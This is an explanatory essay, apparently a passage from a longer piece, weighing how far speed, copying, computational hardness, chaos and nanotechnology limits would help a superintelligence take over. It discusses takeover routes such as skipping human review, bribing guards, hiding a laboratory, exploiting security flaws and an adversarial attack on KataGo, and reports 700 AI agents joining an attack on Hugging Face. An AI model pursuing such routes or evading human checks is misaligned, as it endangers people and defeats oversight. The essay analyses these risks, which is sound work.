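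One reason is that most of the agents weren't writing code. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for mistakes and another fixed them. The comparison also depends on Sumner's guess about the engineers, and he works for the company that sells the model. But even if his guess is several times too high or too low, the example shows many agents working around the clock at roughly human speed, rather than a few working very fast.

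### What do copies add?

Companies and states already combine thousands of minds, and none has taken over the world. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, points out that a corporation can't write an operating system in a minute, however many people it hires. Ten thousand average physicists probably wouldn't have discovered general relativity, either.

Copying helps with that last problem. A company can't hire ten thousand Einsteins, but the owner of one simulated Einstein can run as many copies as the hardware allows. Each copy also starts with all the skills of the original, whereas a company spends years training its experts and loses what they know when they leave.

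Yudkowsky and Soares expect digital minds to trade experiences as well. Sumner's agents shared what they knew less directly, by reading documents as people do, though much faster. Before they started, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote a guide from the discussion. Other agents then worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory and recorded that in a second file.

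The biggest difference between copies of an AI and human employees might be that the copies share goals. Employees want higher pay, resent their bosses and sometimes report crimes to the police. Copies of one AI might have no such conflicts, but being copies doesn't guarantee it. An AI that wanted power for itself would have no obvious reason to want it for its copies. Grace noted that different owners can also give copies different jobs. Sumner deliberately set his agents against each other because he found that an agent that had written code was biased towards accepting it. He had separate agents review the code without seeing the writer's reasoning, and told them to assume the code was wrong.

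Adding workers also creates problems. Among 64 workers, 2,016 pairs could get in each other's way, and among 1,000, almost half a million could. Organisations deal with this by dividing up the work and limiting who has to talk to whom, and Sumner had to do the same. About two minutes into his first attempt at the full translation, one agent set aside everyone's unfinished changes, another brought them back and a third erased work that nobody had saved. He banned the commands responsible and split the agents into four groups, each with its own copy of the code. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

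These are ordinary management problems, and he solved them within days. Larger groups of agents can also work together, and for worse purposes. According to the AI evaluation organisation METR, about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

Copies need hardware, and somebody has to pay for it. Sumner put the cost of his project at about $165,000, or roughly $230 per agent per day. At that price, a million agents would cost about $230 million a day. An AI that starts out on other people's computers would have to earn the money, steal the hardware or become much cheaper to run before it could run a large number of copies. Anyone trying to stop it could also pay for agents.

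### More code, but not much more software

If numbers and speed were enough, we should see it in programming, where AI agents already do much of the work. Two studies from 2026 measured the results.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output, which he measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that someone reviews before it goes in. The company did not limit the developers' use of AI. By April 2026, they were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 percent of all pull requests as written by AI.

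Not all of that increase was due to AI. To remove changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, which gave a main estimate of 1.46 times. Some of their stricter tests gave smaller effects. The developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers consider the company an unusually favourable case.

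The extra work piled up at the review stage. The company's pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Many of the human reviews were approvals without a comment. The company didn't have to reverse a larger share of its changes, which is reassuring, but the reversal rate is a rough measure of quality.

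The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic has hit the same bottleneck: human review now holds up its own programming, even though the company can imagine a future in which 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to study later stages of software development. Developers who adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180 percent more batches of changes, but they worked on 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more software. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but their total use did not. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or people need time to find them.

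The 30 percent figure leaves out agents that work alone. These agents can't release software themselves, so the researchers didn't calculate their effect on releases, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*. The figure therefore shows what happens when people keep control of the last step.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how well extra output from AI can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage. Their estimate of this elasticity of substitution was 0.25, where zero means the extra output can't make up for the shortage at all. Amdahl's law has the same mathematical form with an elasticity of 0.5, so the bottleneck they found is even tighter. For example, if AI and human effort count equally at some stage, unlimited AI could at most double output under Amdahl's law, but could raise it by only about 26 percent with an elasticity of 0.25.

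Bun's translation into Rust seems to be an exception to all this because Sumner had chosen a job with almost no bottlenecks. The agents had the old program to copy, so nobody had to decide what the new one should do. They also had existing tests, with over a million separate checks, that would show within hours whether the new program behaved like the old one. Two days after the first full run, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. The translation went 33 times faster than Sumner's estimate for human engineers, and Willison (2026), a programmer who checked independently, found the Rust version running inside Anthropic's own coding tool, in use on millions of devices. Even so, Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for problems, and users later encountered 19 known new faults, all since fixed.

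So the same kind of AI can speed up one job 33 times and another by less than half. The speedup depends on how much of the job has to wait for something slow, which in ordinary software companies is usually a person.

### Which parts of a takeover would go faster?

People are a bottleneck in software companies partly because the companies choose to keep them involved. The companies could let AI agents review and release everything, and He and colleagues found one moving in that direction. An AI acting against its owners' wishes wouldn't ask for a review, so these studies probably underestimate how fast it could write software for its own purposes. But people might notice any check it skipped.

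Speed and numbers would help some of Bostrom's six superpowers much more than others. Hacking looks most like the Bun project, because computers respond in milliseconds, an attacker can often see at once whether an attempt has worked, and many copies can try different targets. In persuasion, copies could talk to millions of people at the same time, but each person would still answer at human speed and take as long as ever to trust a stranger. An AI would also have to wait for laboratories and factories when developing new weapons, for customers and suppliers when doing economically productive work, and for training runs on expensive hardware when improving itself.

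Yudkowsky and Soares think that a large lead in only one or two respects might be decisive, since the Spanish conquistadors defeated much larger societies without having better brains. But the conquistadors arrived with steel, horses and ships that others had already produced, and they depended heavily on local allies and on diseases to which only they had some resistance. Their victories show what an existing advantage in technology can do, as Crawford argued about empires in general. An AI would first have to turn its speed into such an advantage.

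Numbers might matter more than speed, because one AI can wait for a factory while thousands of others do something else. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, argues that AIs no cleverer than people could take over if there were enough of them. But however many there were, they would still need machines or people to do most physical work for them.

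## What could no intelligence do, however great?

A machine that thought better and faster than people, in any number of copies, would still face limits that apply to every thinker. Some problems take too long to compute, some events can't be predicted because they depend on disturbances too small for anyone to measure, and some contests start from positions too bad for any skill to win from. These limits might count only against reading (b), that a superintelligence could quickly do anything physically possible from any starting position. They would matter much more if they also counted against (c), that it could find some route to defeating humanity from a realistic start.

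### Problems that stay hard for everyone

Some limits on computation are certain. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop running.

Critics of AI risk more often cite problems that a computer can solve, but perhaps not in any useful amount of time. Suppose a delivery company wants the shortest round trip through a set of towns. With 10 towns there are 181,440 routes. With 20 there are about 60 million billion, and a computer that checked a billion routes a second would need almost two years. With 25 it would need nearly ten million years. As with Pinker's blind search through theories, a thousandfold speed-up barely helps, because it lets the computer handle only about two more towns in the same time.

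There are much better methods than checking every route. But nobody has found one that always gives the shortest route and stays fast as the number of towns grows. "Fast" has an exact meaning here: the number of steps grows no quicker than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists use it to define two classes of yes-or-no problems:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve fast.
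- NP contains the problems where, if the answer is yes, a computer can check a proof of it fast. "Is there a route shorter than 1,000 km?" is in NP, because anyone who receives such a route can add up its length.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The delivery problem is NP-hard.

Most computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find. When a reader of *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* questioned the evidence for this, its author replied that "evidence" meant only that nobody had found a fast general method.

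*10 quick takes about AGI* points out that if the conjecture is true, nobody, "even a superintelligence", could have a fast method that is certain to solve every case of an NP-hard problem. Keith Adams, who helped to start Facebook's AI laboratory, thinks computational hardness is a sturdier basis than intelligence for judging what AI can do. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), he complains that fears about AI rest on "intelligence", a word with no technical definition.

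### Getting round a hard problem

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that an AI couldn't rapidly improve itself because the difficulty of designing a mind rises faster than the mind's intelligence. Suppose that making a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard. An AI twice as intelligent as its makers could then design a mind only about 1.4 times as intelligent as they are, or 70 percent of its own level. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen replies that the AI could do better by copying itself. He accepts that each improvement may require more resources than the last, but argues that an AI can also get more computers and doesn't need to improve forever to become much more intelligent than us.

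Branwen's main point is that NP-hardness concerns finding the exact best answer in every possible case. Few real goals require this. Most cases may be much easier than the worst one, and programmers have found the exact shortest tour of 85,900 cities. An answer can also be good enough without being the best. By 2007, someone had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible.

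Sometimes the easiest solution is to change the problem. If a warehouse robot navigates badly, its owner can paint lines on the floor instead of improving its vision.

People face the same hard problems as machines. Perfect play in Go may be harder than anything in NP, but programs still overtook human players, who don't play perfectly either. Branwen quotes Aaronson, who says that robots wouldn't have to solve every NP problem to defeat humanity, only have better rules of thumb than ours.

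Even a modest advantage can decide a contest with many rounds. Branwen calculates that Komodo, one of the best chess programs of 2016, would have scored about 94 percent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would have won a five-game match about 99.8 percent of the time.

Branwen also points out that a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as clever. Human brains grew despite diminishing returns like these.

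Some hard problems have no way round. Cryptographers try to design codes that are hard to break in typical cases, not only in the worst ones, and an almost correct key is useless. If today's best codes are as strong as experts believe, a superintelligence couldn't read a well-encrypted message just by thinking about it. But it might be able to get the message by other means. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency has got at protected data without any mathematical breakthrough, by intercepting computers in the post to plant hardware in them, tapping the cables between data centres and stealing keys.

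Hardness therefore counts heavily against (b) if P and NP differ. It would count against (c) only if every way of defeating humanity required the AI to solve a hard problem exactly, and nobody has shown that.

### How far ahead could anyone see?

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of the research group AI Impacts made the most thorough argument about the limits of prediction in their 2023 investigation of chaos. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so unless you know the starting conditions exactly, your forecast will eventually be worthless, even if you know all the laws involved.

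Suppose the initial error is δ and it grows at a constant rate λ, so that after a time *t* it is δe^(λ*t*). If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, it is good for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The rate λ is the system's Lyapunov exponent, which John D. Cook's blog describes as a measure of how quickly the short run turns into the long run.

If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely makes the forecast useful for about 20 more days, because an error takes about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold. Another 20 days would require measurements a million times more precise than the original.

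Pinball is even harder to predict. Heninger (2023) calculates that the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a bumper.

No amount of intelligence can change this for any system that follows the formula, because it is a mathematical result. Better instruments help a little, but quantum mechanics guarantees that some uncertainty will remain. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson conclude that some tasks leave little room for improvement because even the best possible performance is poor.

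AI Impacts' companion page, *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), uses this to dismiss one kind of takeover story. In the story, an AI locked in a computer says something that slightly alters your tone of voice with the next person you meet. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with tiny factories that can kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because some step in it would depend on something chaotic.

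### Is there a two-week limit on weather forecasts?

The formula overstates how far ahead weather can be forecast. It implies that precise enough measurements would allow forecasts of any length, but small disturbances in the air grow faster than large ones. The physicist Tim Palmer explains the consequence in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024). If a model that divides the atmosphere into boxes can forecast storms seven days ahead, halving the size of the boxes lets it include smaller eddies. But errors in those eddies might grow twice as fast, so the improvement would add only half of seven days. The next halving would add a quarter of seven days, and the one after that an eighth. Even with infinitely small boxes, the total would never exceed 14 days.

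The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made this argument in 1969. According to Palmer, nobody knew as of 2024 whether the equations of fluid motion have this property.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit on weather forecasting. They adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 by GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, until each forecast matched the weather that followed. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86 percent. In 61 cases adjusted over a longer period, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

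They could do this only because they already knew what the weather had done. Whether anyone could find such starting conditions in advance is an open question. The same adjustments reduced the errors of a different model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21 percent, much less than they reduced GraphCast's. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim got a similar improvement by adjusting GraphCast instead of the starting conditions, so some of the original gain may have come from cancelling out GraphCast's faults.

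Palmer describes an experiment in which two researchers made the initial errors a thousand times smaller. These tiny errors grew rapidly in physics-based models, as Lorenz's argument predicts, but not in Pangu-Weather. If GraphCast has the same defect, its results are weak evidence about a limit that depends on tiny errors.

So there is good reason to believe that detailed forecasts have a horizon, but less reason to be confident about where it lies.

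### Can anyone predict a person?

A superintelligence trying to escape or win allies would have more use for predicting people than the weather. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence that brains are chaotic too. In one experiment, connected neurons from a guinea pig were clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Electrical activity across the human brain is also chaotic during an epileptic seizure, with uncertainty doubling in less than about half a second.

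The evidence about healthy human brains is much less clear. Researchers disagree about whether the brain's electrical activity shows chaos or some kind of noise. Toyoizumi, a neuroscientist who has studied the question, told Medical Xpress (2024) that experiments had suggested a butterfly effect in the brain, "but it is still a debate".

Heninger and Johnson think it likely that some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable. For anything in the brain that is chaotic, they argue, even the most accurate physically possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second. An AI then couldn't copy your brain, test a thousand sentences on the copy and choose the one that makes you do what it wants. They conclude that people may be harder to "hack" than some writers on AI suppose. They suggest checking this against the most effective brainwashing humans have managed, but hadn't yet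 done so.

Their argument is stronger against manipulating people by simulating their neurons than against manipulation in general. Con artists rely on knowing how people usually behave, trying something and adapting to the response. An AI also doesn't need to know which person will give in. If it offered a bribe to 100 guards who each had an independent 5 percent chance of accepting, the chance that at least one would accept is more than 99 percent. However, the other guards might report the offer.

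Chaos may also reduce the value of intelligence in long-term planning. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that people advised by limited AI systems could compete with a superintelligence at such planning, because nobody can predict the details that far ahead. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. The data could also mean that leaders need other qualities, such as charisma, and that few people combine these with very high cognitive ability. AI Impacts thinks Barak and Edelman's argument shows that a superintelligence's advantage might be smaller than people expect, but not that it would be close to zero.

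### Steering without forecasting

Players who can't predict a pinball's path can still keep it away from the chaotic parts of the table. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* raised the more basic objection that Heninger's calculation describes a ball nobody is playing, so it can't show how good a player could be.

Heninger's figures show that frequent small corrections can make up for being unable to predict the ball's path far ahead. If the bumpers are about 2.5 cm wide, a player who could correct the path after every two bounces would have to aim to within about a millimetre. A player who had to wait for 12 bounces would have to aim to within the width of an atom.

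*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives another example. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically, but rapid vibration will hold it upright. The post also argues that the argument from chaos would rule out human planning. Chaos is everywhere and planning requires prediction, but humans plan successfully because the world also contains many regularities. Showing that a superintelligence couldn't do far better would require showing that we have already found nearly all of those regularities.

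Nobody has shown that a superintelligence could do almost anything, but a mind can be far more capable than ours and still fall far short of omniscience. For example, neither humans nor chimpanzees can forecast the weather two months ahead, but only humans can build houses with central heating.

According to AI Impacts, controlling a chaotic system requires acting on the same things that the chaos amplifies, before the errors grow too large. Controlling the weather would require daily adjustments, and controlling a brain completely might require intervening at tiny scales inside it more than once a second. An AI that lost its connection to the system would also lose control of it.

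Unlike a pinball table, people can resist by deliberately making themselves hard to predict, for example by choosing at random which guard will be on duty.

For (c), chaos makes some routes much less plausible than others. An AI couldn't rely on taking one well-chosen action and then doing nothing for years. It would need a plan that worked under many conditions, or a way to keep intervening without anyone stopping it.

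### Playing without a queen

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a simpler argument in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel isn't a practised chess player, but he says he could easily beat a superintelligence that had only its king and pawns. He thinks a great human player given a 30-second head start would also beat one at the computer strategy game StarCraft, though he offers no test of this.

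He then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must defeat every nation on Earth, and compares it to starting StarCraft with a single worker when the enemy's bases already cover the map. He argues that being clever doesn't help if no winning strategy exists.

Hoel is right about the king and pawns, but it is surprisingly hard to judge which positions are lost. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a forum post, estimated how strong AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, would be if it started without its queen. On the Elo scale of chess strength, AlphaZero rates about 3,500 and a typical grandmaster about 2,500. Using grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that a pawn is worth around 200 points, the post calculated that a missing queen would reduce AlphaZero to about 1,500, so a grandmaster should "reliably crush" it.

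Leela Chess Zero, a free program built on the same principles, has since played a very large number of such games against people. By the spring of 2024, Leela was starting games without a knight. According to Matthew Sadler's blog, over one month it scored 505 points from 551 blitz games, which usually last a few minutes, and 57 from 61 slower games. Its opponents had an average rating of 2,389.

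Stronger players then took up the challenge, as Kaufman reported on the chess forum TalkChess. The scores come from *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025) and Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) gives the date and time limit of the third match. Each player started with a few minutes on the clock and gained a few seconds after every move.

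| Opponent | Date | Leela played without | Time for each player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexei Sarana, grandmaster | March 2025 | A knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Leela won 12.5–0.5 |
| Levy Rozman, international master | 18 March 2025 | Its queen | 5 minutes + 3 seconds a move | Rozman won 3–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | May 2025 | A knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Leela won 14–2 |
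| Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | After the knight match | A rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |

Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, also drew a match against Leela playing without its queen, in bullet chess, which is even faster than blitz. He was surprised to lose the rook match because he had expected the bigger handicap to make more of a difference.

According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela had played more than a million handicap games by December 2025. When it played blitz without a queen, a player needed to be almost as strong as an international master to break even against it. International masters rank below grandmasters, so at this speed the forum post's forecast of an easy win looks badly wrong. The forecast may still be right for slow games, because people make fewer mistakes when they have time to think,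 and the same report suggests that playing speed matters even more in handicap games than in ordinary ones.

Leela wins these games because people make mistakes. Against perfect play, it would almost certainly lose without its queen, so whether a position is lost in practice depends on the opponent. Sadler explains that in handicap chess, keeping the position tense matters more than finding the objectively best move, and Leela often does well to give up another pawn or two to complicate the game.

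This weakens Hoel's argument without refuting it. Humanity's head start might be equivalent to a knight, a queen or almost the whole board, and nobody has a way to measure it. Leela also had two advantages that an AI attempting a takeover might not have. Its developers could prepare it for how humans play, and it had a million games in which losing did it no harm, whereas an AI attempting a takeover might get only one chance. But Leela's opponents always knew that they were playing a game and that Leela was trying to win, while people might not notice a takeover until it was well advanced. People might also give an AI some of the missing pieces, as one of Hoel's readers suggested, imagining humanity simply handing over control.

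### A bad player that beats a superhuman one

Extraordinary skill doesn't rule out serious mistakes. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It eventually won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo was playing at a superhuman level. Yet the attacking program was so poor at Go that human amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger KataGo didn't respond to until too late. Strong human players learned the trick and used it without a computer's help.

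The weakness proved hard to remove. In 2024 a group that included some of the same researchers tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the trick, repeatedly retraining it against new attackers, and building a Go program with a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the earlier attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three.

If a superintelligence had weaknesses like this, people might beat it without being cleverer. But Wang and colleagues could practise against a copy of KataGo that never changed or tried to hide anything. People might be able to do the same with an AI before releasing it, but probably not afterwards. An AI could also practise against copies of our security software, and might find a flaw that no human had noticed.

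### Why (b) fails and (c) survives

The game with only a king and pawns is a counterexample to reading (b). The laws of nature allow the human to blunder on every move, so winning is physically possible, but no amount of intelligence can make a careful opponent do so. Chaos provides another kind of counterexample. A hurricane might hit Miami on a particular day next year, but nobody could reliably arrange that today with a single push.

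Reading (c) is harder to refute because it lets the AI choose its route. If one route depends on breaking a strong code or forecasting an election years ahead, the AI can look for another. To use these limits against (c), a critic has to show that every promising route runs into at least one of them, or that humanity's starting advantage is too large for any route to work. But a defender can't assume there are endless routes, since each has to cope with surprises and opponents, and the AI starts with no army or factories. Many of the routes defenders propose begin with the AI acquiring such things, often with technology that doesn't exist yet.

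## How soon could it build technology that humans cannot?

The most disputed of these technologies is molecular nanotechnology, which means building things molecule by molecule with machines too small to see. The engineer Eric Drexler set out the theory in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the factory supporters hope for, perhaps small enough to sit on a desktop, which would turn simple molecules such as natural gas into many different products with every atom in its planned place.

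A factory like this might also build a copy of itself. Ten rounds of copying would turn one into about a thousand, and thirty rounds into about a billion. An AI that began with no army or industry could then build both, so the idea often appears in takeover scenarios. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI does almost all the design work by thinking. It starts with crude machines made of protein, and each generation builds a better one.

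### What living cells prove

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that tiny self-copying factories already exist. Algae can be a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and double their numbers in less than a day. They contain ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and join small molecules into proteins. Essentially the same ribosomes build proteins in bacteria, fruit flies and porcupines. Proteins can also arrange other materials, as they do when a body makes bone.

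Yudkowsky and Soares consider biology only a lower bound on what is possible. Evolution works by small changes, each of which usually has to be useful on its own, so it can't redesign anything from scratch. A nerve between a giraffe's brain and its throat runs about fifteen feet, down the neck and back up, because it took a direct route in the giraffe's fish ancestors. Evolution also builds mostly with proteins, which hold their shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Human engineers have already outdone biology in some ways. Aircraft, for example, carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds and fly more than ten times as fast.

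Calculation can sometimes show what is possible long before anyone can build it. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that a speck of dust could store the text of every book ever written, if each bit of information took up 100 atoms. He knew this was a safe estimate because DNA needs only about 50. The storage chip in a modern memory card is nearly five times as wide as his speck and holds about a fifty-seventh as much. His calculation was still a far better guide to what was possible than most people's intuitions in 1959. In 1998 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell, a tiny diamond pressure tank. It would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a real cell of the same volume, but nobody can currently build one.

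Algae are strong evidence that machines which work like cells are possible, but much weaker evidence for diamond machines that outdo cells, since no living thing is made of diamond. *Grey goo is unlikely*, a forum post, uses the word "nanobots" only for self-copying machines that are fundamentally different from all life and superior to it. One of its objections is that a machine made largely of a rare material couldn't find enough of it to multiply in the wild. Even algae and bacteria often stop growing because they run short of iron.

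Yudkowsky and Soares's "best guess" is that a superintelligence could build such machines, because the job seems to them to require mostly thinking, with a fairly short period of testing. Most of the dispute is about that guess.

### Two carbon atoms on a diamond

The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers that began in the early 2000s, tried to turn Drexler's ideas into a working machine. A computational physicist who writes as titotal describes the project in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). The group planned to build with diamondoid, a family of strong, cage-shaped molecules made of carbon and hydrogen. It expected to have many tools assembling complex structures in parallel by 2023, and to sell nanofactories by 2030.

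The first task was to pick up a pair of carbon atoms with a tiny tool and place the pair on a diamond surface. This is hard because a tool that small can't grip anything. It has to bond to the atoms and then break the bond at the right moment. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall and then tearing your hand away.

In the group's simulations, the atoms could stay stuck to the tool when it pulled away. With the best tip in one early study, this happened in four out of five attempts. Two tools that touched could also fuse and become useless. In a later simulation by the same researchers, the tool worked every time, but titotal doubted this result, and nobody tested it on real diamond.

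The only experimental team on the project, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty, gave up on diamond after ten months. Only one group had ever imaged the relevant surface atom by atom, and without an image nobody could tell whether the tool had worked. The team switched to silicon and used a tool to flip a tiny mechanical switch. By 2013 research on diamondoid assembly had almost stopped, though a reader told titotal that two or three private companies were still pursuing it.

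titotal guesses that at the current pace Drexler's machines are at least 60 years away, if anyone ever builds them. But the current pace is that of a field in which hardly anyone works, so the figure says little about what a large effort could do. One reader complained that titotal had mainly assessed near-term human research, when the disagreement was about a superintelligence.

People could also disagree about whether better thinking would have prevented the failure on diamond. titotal says that theoreticians easily miss practical problems like this one, and that they are almost impossible for anyone but an expert in the field to predict. A superintelligence would be an expert, so it might have foreseen the trouble with imaging and started with silicon. It would still have needed to find out how its tools behaved on silicon.

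### Why not calculate everything?

If a computer could predict exactly how atoms behave, an AI could test its machines without a laboratory. Physicists already know the necessary laws, but titotal stresses that nobody can solve the equations exactly except for very small systems.

titotal's own field offers an example. Electrons in a solid can't have just any energy, and many materials have a range of energies that no electron can have. The width of this range, the band gap, determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. In theory a physicist can calculate it from one equation, the Schrödinger equation. But each electron affects all the others, so the calculation has to cover every combination of their positions.

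Suppose you describe space crudely, with only ten points in each of three directions. One electron then has 1,000 possible positions, and two electrons have a million combinations of positions. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. That gives 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

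Physicists therefore use approximations. One common method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of electrons, but its band gaps are often wrong by a factor of two. A more accurate method takes time proportional to the fourth power. If a calculation for 100 electrons takes a minute with the quick method and 100 minutes with the accurate one, larger calculations take this long on the same computer:

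| Number of electrons | Quick method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even the accurate method can get the band gap of diamond wrong by about 8 percent. A ribosome has more than 100,000 atoms, most of which have several electrons.

These figures apply to the methods people know. Better approximations may exist, and machine learning has already produced some faster ones. They would still need checking against measurements, at least where nobody has tried them before. An AI could also avoid much of the calculation, as engineers do. They simulate a single transistor in detail, then treat it as a simple part when they design a whole circuit. This works because the transistor has been tested. Simulation can therefore save many experiments once somebody has a set of reliable parts, but it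 helps least with making the first ones.

### Would it work the first time?

The 2023 forum post *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* argues that even a superintelligence would need first-rate laboratories and repeated trials. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already studied every component. Nobody has a comparable catalogue of components for nanomachines. An AI could start from living cells instead, but making them communicate and run complex instructions would also take a great deal of research. It couldn't learn what it needed by hiding its work inside unrelated experiments, because the missing facts are specific to nanomachines.

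Yudkowsky replied that people had used the same style of argument about proteins, which are chains that fold into complicated shapes. In 2008, people told him that not even a superintelligence could predict the shape from the chain. He had considered predicting the shape the hardest step on the way to nanotechnology. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that was far from superintelligent, later learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins.

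He also argued that a designer has an easier job than someone who studies nature. A biologist has to predict how the proteins that evolution produced will fold, while a designer can choose only proteins that fold in a simple, reliable and predictable way. Similarly, someone building a bridge doesn't need to calculate the strength of every possible bridge, only of one that will stand, and can make it stronger than the calculations require.

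The first reply and the delivery problem both illustrate that what looks hopeless in general may be manageable in practice. But AlphaFold learned from a large database of natural proteins, whose shapes researchers had spent decades measuring. No such database exists for diamondoid machines. Another reader pointed out in 2023 that AlphaFold still made mistakes and that predicting how proteins fold when they interact was a harder problem. Those limitations have been shrinking, and by 2024 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, could also point to AlphaProteo, a DeepMind program that designs new proteins.

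The second reply is stronger, but it too depends on earlier measurements. A defender of Yudkowsky's view quoted Drexler's point that engineers find the strength of a grade of steel by looking it up in a table or pulling a sample until it breaks, rather than calculating it from the laws of physics. They can then use that figure to design any number of bridges. An AI would have many such tables for proteins but very few for diamondoid. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore strongest for machines that most resemble cells.

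The same defender thinks that people need so many experiments partly because they reason badly. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and each works only if the designer has understood it correctly. With a 95 percent chance of success at each step, the whole plan works 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent a step, it works 82 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it works 98 percent of the time. So a modest improvement in reliability could turn a plan that needs several trials into one that probably works at once. (The calculation assumes the steps succeed or fail independently, and that there is only one way to do each.)

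This helps only with mistakes in reasoning. If the existing data fit two theories equally well, a perfect reasoner will know that it can't tell which is right. It can do an experiment to find out, or look for a design that works under both theories.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei tries to work out how much waiting for experiments would slow down a very capable AI, focusing on benevolent uses, especially medicine. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots hardly help. Similarly, he thinks we should ask what a job needs besides intelligence, and he lists five things that could run short or get in the way.

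| Limit | Amodei's example | Would it hold back an AI that opposed us? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for earlier ones | Yes |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them | Yes, unless existing data already contain the answer |
| Inherent complexity | Nobody can forecast a chaotic system much further ahead by being cleverer | Yes |
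| Human constraints | Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow down useful inventions | It could break the rules, but people might resist |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light, and computing takes a minimum amount of energy | Yes |

The last column does not come from Amodei, who assumes an AI that respects people's laws and wishes and says that a misaligned one is a separate subject. A misaligned AI could skip a clinical trial, but it might also have to keep its laboratory secret, which would slow it down. Each experiment takes time and gives people another chance to notice it. titotal thinks we would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping an AI that tried to build Drexler's machines, if we bothered to look.

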